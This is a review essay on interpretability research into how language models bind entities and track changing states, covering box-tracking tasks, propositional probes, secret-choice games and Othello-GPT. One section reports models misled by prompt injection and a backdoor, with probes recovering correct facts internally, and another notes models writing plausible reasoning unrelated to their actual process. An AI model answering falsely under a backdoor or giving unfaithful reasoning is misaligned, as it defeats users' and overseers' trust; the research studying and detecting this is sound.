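Every item in a list of two is either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed why this matters by testing lists of up to 20 pairs. In a shortened version of the paper's original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Copying the activation at the final token from the counterfactual into the original distinguishes three ways of finding the answer.

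| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Predicted answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the position "second" | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The last prediction is ambiguous, since the model would also say "pie" if the activation contained the finished answer. A second version of the test used a counterfactual in which Ann loves cod, a food that isn't in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when the activation was changed at the layer under study, but it did when the change was made one layer later. The earlier activation must have contained a pointer rather than the answer, and the pointer had nothing to point to in the original text.

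With 20 pairs, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby places in the list, suggesting that the position information was only approximate. The other two mechanisms were more precise. The lexical mechanism works best when the answer comes after the word that the question mentions. When the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", the model relies on the reflexive mechanism, because information about "tea" can't be stored at the earlier word "Tim".

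Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives a score to each item $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve, which spreads the positional signal over neighbouring items and is widest in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms favours a single item. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, gave the items after a swap. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). The formula has 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20, but the researchers fitted them to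 5,600 sets of probabilities and tested the formula on other sets, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result.

The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also separates the positional and lexical signals in the vectors that attention heads compare, and intervenes on each. The tests with two pairs were therefore correct about those texts but gave too simple a picture of binding, because they used lists in which position is most reliable.

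These results may also explain some mistakes that models make with long texts. When the researchers inserted 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the pairs, the positional signal almost disappeared for all pairs in the first half of the list except the first, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. A model might then retrieve the wrong link even if it had stored every link correctly.

### Turning activations into statements

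Binding tags also let researchers read whole facts from a model. Probes like Li and colleagues' can only test statements that the researcher has already thought of. The method in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead builds statements out of parts. It first probes for concepts such as "Greg" and "Italy", then uses the binding between them to work out who lives where (*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

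The experiments used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in all. Linear probes pick out the names, countries, occupations and foods among the tokens. The method matches each country, occupation or food to the name with the most similar tag. If the tag for "Peru" is more similar to the tag for "Greg" than to the tag for "Laura", the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

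To compare tags, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that contains them and found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When they swapped two names' activations in these dimensions, the model swapped the two people's countries in its answers. This also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found the dimensions using texts with only two people.

They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also tried to make the model answer wrongly, either by putting misleading text in the prompt (prompt injection) or by training it to misbehave on certain inputs (a backdoor). Each score below is the number of correct statements that the method or the model gave, divided by the number of distinct statements that appear in its output, the correct set, or both. A perfect score is 1.

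| Texts | Model's own answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, with a backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes did almost as well with prompt injection as without it, while the model's score fell by about half. With the backdoor, the model got every fact wrong, but the probes could still recover most of them from inside it. When the model showed gender bias, the probes also matched the text more closely than its answers did. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood a text, at least when there is another reason for the error.

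The probes are less reliable than these scores suggest. They recovered all six facts in only 55% of the short stories. In texts with three people, the tags of the second and third were hard to tell apart, although swapping them still worked. Every text also states its facts outright, so the probes only have to recover which facts go with which person. A record of a changing situation would also have to show which facts are no longer true.

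### Directions that work only during an intervention

An intervention can change the answer through a part of the activations that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that one number in the activations is 1 when the key is in Box 1 and −1 when it is in Box 2, but no later layer uses it. Another number is always 0 in ordinary runs, but later layers would change the answer if it were anything else. The pair is therefore (1, 0) for Box 1 and (−1, 0) for Box 2. Copying both numbers from a Box 2 text into a Box 1 text doesn't change the answer, because the second number stays at 0.

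Suppose a researcher uses an automatic search to find a direction that changes the answer. The search may return the diagonal, which combines the two numbers equally. Copying only the component along the diagonal turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the answer changes because the second number is no longer 0. The researcher would seem to have found the model's record of the key's location, but the swap has created a signal that never occurs in ordinary runs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite a warning by Makelov and others about such "interpretability illusions", and a reply by Wu and others that disputes some of the criticism.

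Feng and colleagues used an automatic search to find a subspace in which they could swap the first and second person's tags, but the same subspace didn't work for the second and third. Propositional probes built on this subspace recovered all six facts in at most about 1% of the texts of each kind, while the original probes did so in 97% of the template texts.

This problem doesn't affect the beer result, which Prakash and colleagues got both when they copied a selected subspace and when they copied the whole vector. The model itself produces the whole vector when it processes the other story, so the search for a subspace could not have created the signal.

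### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues raise a more general objection. To test an algorithm on part of an activation, researchers use a map to rearrange the activation into separate variables, replace one variable, and then reverse the map. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require it to be. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, researchers can fit any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network solves the task.

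This resembles the problem of a probe that does the tracking itself. If every text produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the text from its activation and compute what the algorithm would do. When mapping back to activations, it can produce one that makes the network give the matching answer.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence in which one of two friends gives something to the other, so the right answer is the name of the friend who receives it. Using a non-linear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

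The last result is the best reply to the objection, because it shows that linear maps can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. Feng and Steinhardt added and subtracted vectors, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole ones, so neither used a map flexible enough to compute the algorithm itself. A weaker reply is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that the map will work on new inputs, but they measured the 100% on examples they hadn't used to fit the map.

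A search limited to linear maps will miss anything that a model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly, but such variables would be hard to find with mostly linear tools. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store those sequences non-linearly, and researchers have disagreed about whether a model trained on games of Othello also stores information this way.

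### Correct answers and simple texts

Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments only on stories that the model had answered correctly. This excludes few stories for Llama-3-70B, which answers 95% of the basic stories correctly and 92% of those that say who can see whom. But the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Llama-3-8B answers only 35% and 9% correctly, and the experiments don't show why it gets the others wrong. It might never store the right links, or it might store them but fail to match the pointer to the address. Researchers could distinguish these two failures by running Harding's correction test on the wrong answers.

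The texts are also much simpler than a novel or a contract. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which does include a change of state, lists several limits that apply beyond its own experiments. Its objects are single tokens, its boxes have alphabetical names, and each text contains only one swap. A circuit that reproduces most of a model's performance may also leave out backup components that do the same job.

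In most of the binding experiments, the situation described in the text doesn't change. Bob fills the bottle with beer once and it stays full, so the link that the model stores at "beer" is still correct when the model reads the question. If Carla then poured the beer away, that link would be out of date, and the model would have to store a new one or work out the change when asked. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of every box in Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream at the final token, so a model that stores links as it reads doesn't necessarily keep them all up to date in one place.

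## Whether the state is built during reading or at the question

At the end of the two-box story, the coin is in Box 1 and the key is in Box 2. A model could work this out as it reads, before any question, by updating the global state after every sentence. This is called incremental tracking. The model could instead store separate pieces of information at the words it has read, such as a link between the key and Box 1 and a mark that someone has moved the key. It would then combine the relevant pieces into a local state when a question names an object or a box.

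The binding experiments fit both accounts, since in most of their texts nothing changes.

### Probing for one box and for all of them

Tang and colleagues tested the two accounts on stories with seven boxes. They reworded the opening to "The apple is in Box 0", so that a model couldn't complete "Box 0 contains the" by copying a phrase. They probed the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model names an object.

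To look for the global state at the final token, the researchers trained 100 global probes, one for each object in the dataset, to classify the object's location as one of the seven boxes or "not present". They also trained 100 local probes to predict only whether an object was in the box being asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on objects that the text mentioned, where guessing gives about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. The final token therefore carries some information about objects in other boxes, but little about which boxes they are in. The results for Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

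The local score is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time if a text mentions ten objects and the box holds one. But the local probes also found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. Guessing would do far worse, since there are 100 possible objects and at most three in a box.

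The model might still go through the changes in order after reading the question, one layer after another. If so, probes should do best on the box's earlier contents at earlier layers than on its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that the earlier contents were harder to read, and that the probes did best on them at about the same layers as on the final contents. One would expect this if the model computes only the final contents, because they share many objects with the earlier ones. The model seems to combine the changes in parallel.

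A bigger worry is that CodeLlama-13B can barely do the task in this form. Even when the researchers left out empty boxes, it listed a box's contents correctly only 12.6% of the time after one change to that box and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56% with the same bare prompt, though two worked examples raised it to 91.3% after one change and 57.3% after seven. The probes used the bare prompt. A model may lack a global state because it often fails to track the boxes, so the result is weaker evidence about models that track them well. The comparison across layers is less affected by this problem, because it used only questions the model had answered correctly.

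### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Tang and colleagues then asked how a model handles each kind of change without building up the state. The model handles putting an object in a box much as it handles the opening description. It links the object to the box number, then uses a lookback to retrieve the object when it reaches the question. Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves the object out.

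Researchers compared stories with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1". The sentence lowered the apple's rank among the model's candidates for the next word when the question was about Box 1, as it should, but it also did so, to a lesser extent, when the question was about another box. Most of the other models they checked, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, showed the same effect. The model apparently tags the object as removed and then suppresses it whichever box the question is about.

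Word order may help explain this. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", "jar" comes before the box number, so the tag at "jar", which the model uses, can't specify a box. The signal at the box number also gets weaker in later sentences, while the one at the object stays about as strong.

The boxes task can't detect this flaw. No two objects in a story share a name, objects are removed only from boxes that contain them, and every object put into a box has not appeared in the story before. Once someone removes the jar from Box 2, there is no jar in any box, so deleting the jar from the whole story gives the same answers as deleting it from Box 2.

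The researchers predicted that models would fail in three situations the task leaves out, and wrote 300 stories for each. The failure rate below is how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer. The repair rate is the share of those failures that the researchers corrected by erasing the tag at the object's name in the single layer where this worked best.

| Situation | Example with the key | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
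|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box it isn't in | The key is in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 2. What is in Box 1? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two objects share a name | There is a key in each box. Remove the key from Box 2. What is in Box 1? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| A removed object comes back | Remove the key from Box 1. Put the key in Box 2. What is in Box 2? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

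The first row is the least convincing because the instruction is impossible. A human reader might assume that the writer meant the box with the key in it and answer that Box 1 is now empty. The returning object is a cleaner test, and the larger model almost always passes it. Its 50% repair rate means little because it failed only about three of the 300 stories (1%). Erasing the tag helped the smaller model least with returning objects. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the model must also work out that the return came after the removal, which erasing a tag can't fix.

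These results support the removal tag much more strongly than a probe alone could, since the researchers used the tag to predict errors that nobody had tested for. They are weaker evidence against incremental tracking, because a model could update a record after every sentence and still confuse two keys if the record had only one entry for "key".

### Swaps that redirect retrieval

Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg studied a different change in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items of Box R and Box S and asks what Box R contains. A model could store the new contents after reading the swap, or it could keep the original links and change which one it follows when the question comes. In the second case, suppose the links for Boxes R, S and T are numbered 0, 1 and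 2. Asked about Box R after the swap, the model would follow link 1 and retrieve "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it. It would follow link 0 for Box S and still follow link 2 for Box T.

Oh and Demberg traced the information by copying activations between pairs of texts. In Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the object went directly from "sock" in the opening to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. They also compared copying at the full stop after the swap with copying at the colon after "Answer", where the model responds. If the model had a complete new state by the full stop, copying there should have changed the answers about all the boxes that differed, but it had a clear effect only on the box that the original question was about. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect that was more consistent across the boxes. Some information about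 the swap is therefore present before the question, but the model seems to work out most of the result afterwards.

They traced the process to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 of 1,024 heads reached 84%, compared with 99% for the full model.

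A small circuit could carry out either method, so what the heads do is better evidence. One group of heads selects a position in the text rather than carrying over an object. The researchers replaced only this group's attention pattern with the pattern from another text, in which the answer was in the first position. The score for "rabbit", the object in that position in the original text, rose by 6.79, while the score for "egg", the object at the matching place in a control text, rose by only 0.26.

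The same group had this role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not clearly in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The models also differed in how they match links. In the Gemma models, but not the Llama models, changing the link number in both the question and the stored text cancelled the effect of changing either one alone, much as exchanging both sets of tags did in Feng and Steinhardt's work. The results held up when Oh and Demberg added more boxes and an irrelevant second swap.

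### Where else a state could be

A linear probe that fails at one token doesn't rule out a state spread over many tokens. Tang and colleagues also tried every other word in the question and the full stop after the last change, but the final "the" gave the best results. The full stop is the most relevant of these positions for testing incremental tracking because it comes before the question.

They also tested whether the vectors for the latest sentence about each box record that box's complete contents. After "Put the watch in Box 1", for example, the vector at "1" might record both the watch and a peach that was already there. The model would then have an up-to-date record of every box's contents, each at a different place in the text. The table gives the results of probes for the contents of a single box. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe identified, and precision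 is the share of objects it identified that were actually in the box.

| Model | Where the probe read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | "the", at the end of the question | 63% | 57% |
| CodeLlama-13B | the box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | the box number in each change | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | the box number in each change | 51% | 15% |

The last two rows are evidence against up-to-date cards, but the researchers ran those probes only on the last layer, because the probes at "the" did best near the end of the network. At "the", the model is about to name the contents, whereas after the box number in a sentence describing a change, it usually has to predict a full stop. The removal tag was easiest to read around layers 5 to 10, so a record of the contents may also have been clearer in those layers. In a separate test of whether tags from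 earlier sentences carry over to later box numbers, the probe did little better than chance.

None of these probes combined the activations from several tokens. Oh and Demberg's test also used a single token, the full stop. After a swap, the model might store "second object" at one box's name and "first object" at the other's, which together would record the new state of both boxes. Copying only the activations at the full stop would miss this. A better test would copy the activations at both names at once and then ask about each box. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a decoder's failure does not prove that no representation exists. Its own first decoder failed partly because it was insensitive to which label was which.

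*WMIP* (2026) gave 18 models a series of one-point changes to several quantities, then asked for the value of one quantity after its first, second or third change. The models were right 53.3%, 36.4% and 30.0% of the time, respectively. This decline suggests that the models add up the changes when asked, since a later value requires adding more of them. If they overwrote a record as they read, the latest value should be the easiest to give. But errors could also build up in a running record, and five of the models reached the length limit in most of their responses, so this evidence is weak.

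### Whether an answer assembled on demand counts

Suppose a model works out the contents of a box only when asked. One objection to calling this a situation representation is that the information it stores while reading doesn't describe the current situation. The model stores that the key was in Box 1 and that someone moved it, and it has to work out from those facts where the key is now. It also has no rule that takes one complete state and produces the next.

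However, the notes contain more than the text itself. The model has already linked objects to boxes and marked some objects as removed, and changing those marks changes its answers. Karttunen's imagined device needed a file for each individual with all the text's information about it, and such a file can also hold many outdated facts. When the question comes, the model also computes the contents of the box in question, and the result is an internal representation of at least one part of the situation.

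People seem to build some of the state while reading and some when asked. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that readers update their situation models as they go, though perhaps not for where things are. A reader who hasn't followed where the characters are standing can often work it out when asked, either from memory or by turning back a page. Drożdż and Heilbron found that complexity lowers accuracy in both people and language models, but this doesn't show that the two use the same method. More objects would overload a record kept during reading, but they would also make it easier to pick the wrong object when searching back through what was read.

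I think the local state that a model assembles at the question represents part of a situation, while the notes represent a history from which the model can work out the rest.

If the model builds a single record during reading, and that record wrongly places the key in Box 1 instead of Box 2, its answers to "Where is the key?" and "What is in Box 2?" will both reflect that mistake. If it works out each answer separately when asked, it can get one right and the other wrong.

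### State kept in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid much of this difficulty by listing the contents of every box after each change. The next step then needs only the latest list and one more sentence. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the tags have to last over a shorter stretch of text.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a magician's routine to compare models with and without written reasoning. The model thinks of four numbers without revealing them. It then follows instructions to repeat the sequence, move numbers around, set one aside and discard others until one is left. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number always matches the one set aside. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave matching numbers in 26% of trials, and most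 did so in less than 6%. Among models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini in only 54.

Huang and colleagues call written reasoning a bypass, because the text holds the numbers that the activations did not. That seems right about memory. Success with written reasoning still shows that the model can read a state from the text and apply a change to it correctly, which it would also need to do to simulate a situation internally. It doesn't show that the model could track the state through several changes without the text.

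A correct list also doesn't prove that the model used it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model sometimes wrote plausible reasoning for a conclusion it had reached by a different internal process. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to look for this. A second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, reads the first model's activations at five points before the first model states its answer. For the boxes, a simpler check would be to change one line of the list and let the model continue. If the later lines and the answer follow the altered line, the model is relying on the written state. If the answer stays correct, the model has either kept the state elsewhere or gone back to the story.

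### Choices that a model doesn't write down

The magician's routine differs from the boxes task in one important way: the text never gives the starting numbers. Huang and colleagues used two other tests of this kind. In one, a user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and a scripted reply confirms that it has. The researchers then asked about each number in separate conversations, 200 times each. A model that had settled on one number, and answered honestly, would satisfy

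$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

Seven of the 17 models never answered yes to any number, so their sum was zero. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, close to one, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, so the first result was probably a coincidence. When models answered yes, it was most often to seven.

The other test was a guessing game in which GPT-4o had to pick an everyday object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. The model contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still did so in 72.5% of games when Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step and gave it the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and so on. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden choice, but most of the contradictions can be explained without it.

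In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly pick one of ten numbers or things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked. In the number game, GPT-4o's selection changed on 43% of turns. Written reasoning didn't reliably make selections more stable. It raised the rate of change from 38% to 54% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and lowered it from 100% to 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' internal goals were drifting.

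Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that there may have been no choice to drift from. A standard language model's activations depend only on its fixed parameters and the text so far. When it is asked to choose secretly and replies only "DONE", every run of the game has the same text and therefore the same activations, so the runs can't contain different secret numbers. In tests on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the later answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared.

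Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn a similar argument into a proof. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "cot", and the player guesses "a". The right reply depends on the secret word, but a model given only the public conversation has the same information in both cases, so its reply can't be right in both.

The proof allows a model to compute one particular choice from the opening prompt and keep to it. A program that always chose "cat", for example, would never contradict itself, and the player wouldn't know the word in advance. But a model can't hold a different secret in each of several identical conversations. Whether models make such a fixed choice is a question for experiments, and the spread of answers in Shkolnikov's tests suggests that those two models did not.

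Baldelli and colleagues tested this by stopping games after four turns. They asked one copy of the conversation for the secret word and asked other copies about five words that fitted the clues. Four open models confirmed only their own word in 2% to 12% of games. When the system kept the models' private reasoning between turns, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%. With a private note that the model rewrote each turn, usually in under 100 tokens, it was 76% to 100%. In both cases the secret was again in text that the model could read but the player couldn't.

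Models can prepare some things without writing them down. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words active in a model before it had written the line that would end with one of them. The model may not have chosen among the candidates yet, but they are unstated information that bears on later words. In other cases the commitment comes late. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that supported different answers and looked for signs of which one a model would follow. In a Qwen model, a probe predicted this almost perfectly while the answer was forming, but much less accurately at the end of the prompt.

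When a model picks a secret number, nothing in the conversation determines it, so the model can't look it up later unless it recorded its choice. The key's location, however, follows from the story, and the model can still attend to every sentence about it. A model that can't keep a secret number may therefore still track the key, either by updating a record as it reads or by looking back at those sentences when asked.

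## Models trained on small artificial worlds

Researchers rarely know everything in a large language model's training data, so they can't rule out that it included texts much like their test stories. They avoid this problem when they train a small transformer from scratch on an artificial world, such as a board game. They then know every sequence in the training data and the true state after every move. They can also train the model on the moves alone, with no description of the state.

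### Othello moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move is one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". The data doesn't include the board, the disc colours or the rules.

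In "Emergent World Representations", one version of an Othello-playing network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, a third version was trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain its performance.

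Li et al. (2023) trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations of a model trained on random Othello games. Linear probes did badly, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Li et al. concluded that the model stored the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white.

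| Method | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the likeliest content of each square | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A linear probe for black discs would therefore have to reverse its weights after every move, but its weights are fixed once it is trained.

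Both teams then edited the model's activations to change the board they represented. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results (0.10 errors) just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction (0.02 errors).

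These results meet most of the criteria for a learned and causal representation. The exception is which squares are occupied, because a simple map can recover that from the list of moves. The colours, however, depend on how the earlier moves interacted. The impossible boards are especially good evidence because the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them.

The finding doesn't depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, and all of them had error rates below 0.1% with the full set of random games. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the separate probes for each square can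 be derived from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds them. The model's representation of the board is therefore more like a single record in a common format than 64 unrelated facts.

### A board worked out from local rules

A record of the board could still come from a messy computation. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found that the model computes this record using many rules that each cover a few squares. According to one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player after the move, and later layers then have to correct the error.

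The researchers also found neurons that respond to the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and individual neurons in three middle layers detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons mainly responded to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the model has only rules like these, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a more general algorithm.

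Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) supported part of this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model stopped predicting a legal move about ten times as often if that pattern made the move legal as it did if a different pattern made the same move legal. But more than half of the layer's neurons did not fit a short rule, and they cite work by Maar on circuits that track changes of ownership across the game without such rules.

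Readers of Lin and colleagues' post objected that a general algorithm might look just like a set of local checks inside a transformer. A normal program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, nobody could see the loop that generated them. Another reader pointed out that the obvious method, replaying the game, takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the model has only eight layers.

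At each move, Othello-GPT's early layers have to work out the board again from partly processed information about earlier moves, because they don't have access to the finished board from the previous move. For example, if the model finishes the board after move 20 in layer 6, only layer 7 and above can use that board at move 21, but the new board should already be complete by layer 6. Othello-GPT therefore represents the current state but doesn't meet the updating criterion, which requires a rule that turns one complete state into the next.

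The local rules all contribute to one board, and editing that board changes the predicted moves, so I don't think they count against the representation itself. They do make the board more likely to be wrong in unusual positions. The board also isn't the only source of the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average.

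The model's uncertainty can also grow while its top predictions remain legal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect-4 to show how little legal moves may prove. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full. Now take a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states in which no column is full is

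$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%$$

In all these states, every move the model could make is legal, so it would score nearly perfectly on a test of single moves even though it represents nothing about the board.

A better test uses longer sequences of moves. If a column has three free spaces on one board and four on another, a player can drop four more discs into it only on the second board. The random model fails this test because it accepts the same moves on every board.

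Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the true states after histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations the rules allow from state $q$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set the model accepts after history $s$. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, usually 1%.

The compression test uses two histories that reach the same state. The model should treat them alike:

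$$q_1 = q_2 \;\Rightarrow\; L^m(s_1) = L^m(s_2)$$

A pair of histories scores 0 if the researchers find a continuation that the model accepts after one history but rejects after the other, and 1 otherwise.

The distinction test uses histories that reach different states. Let $B^W$ be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B^m$ the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

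$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

Recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. The random Connect-4 model treats all histories alike, so its recall is zero. It would still get a perfect score for compression, so neither test is enough alone.

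### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi trips on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They used real pickup and drop-off points and generated the routes in three ways: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

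| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Even the best of the three models treated two routes to the same place differently half of the time, though all three seem to represent the city's layout by the older measures. The best model's compression score was perfect when the researchers checked only the next turn, but fell to 0.50 when they checked longer continuations.

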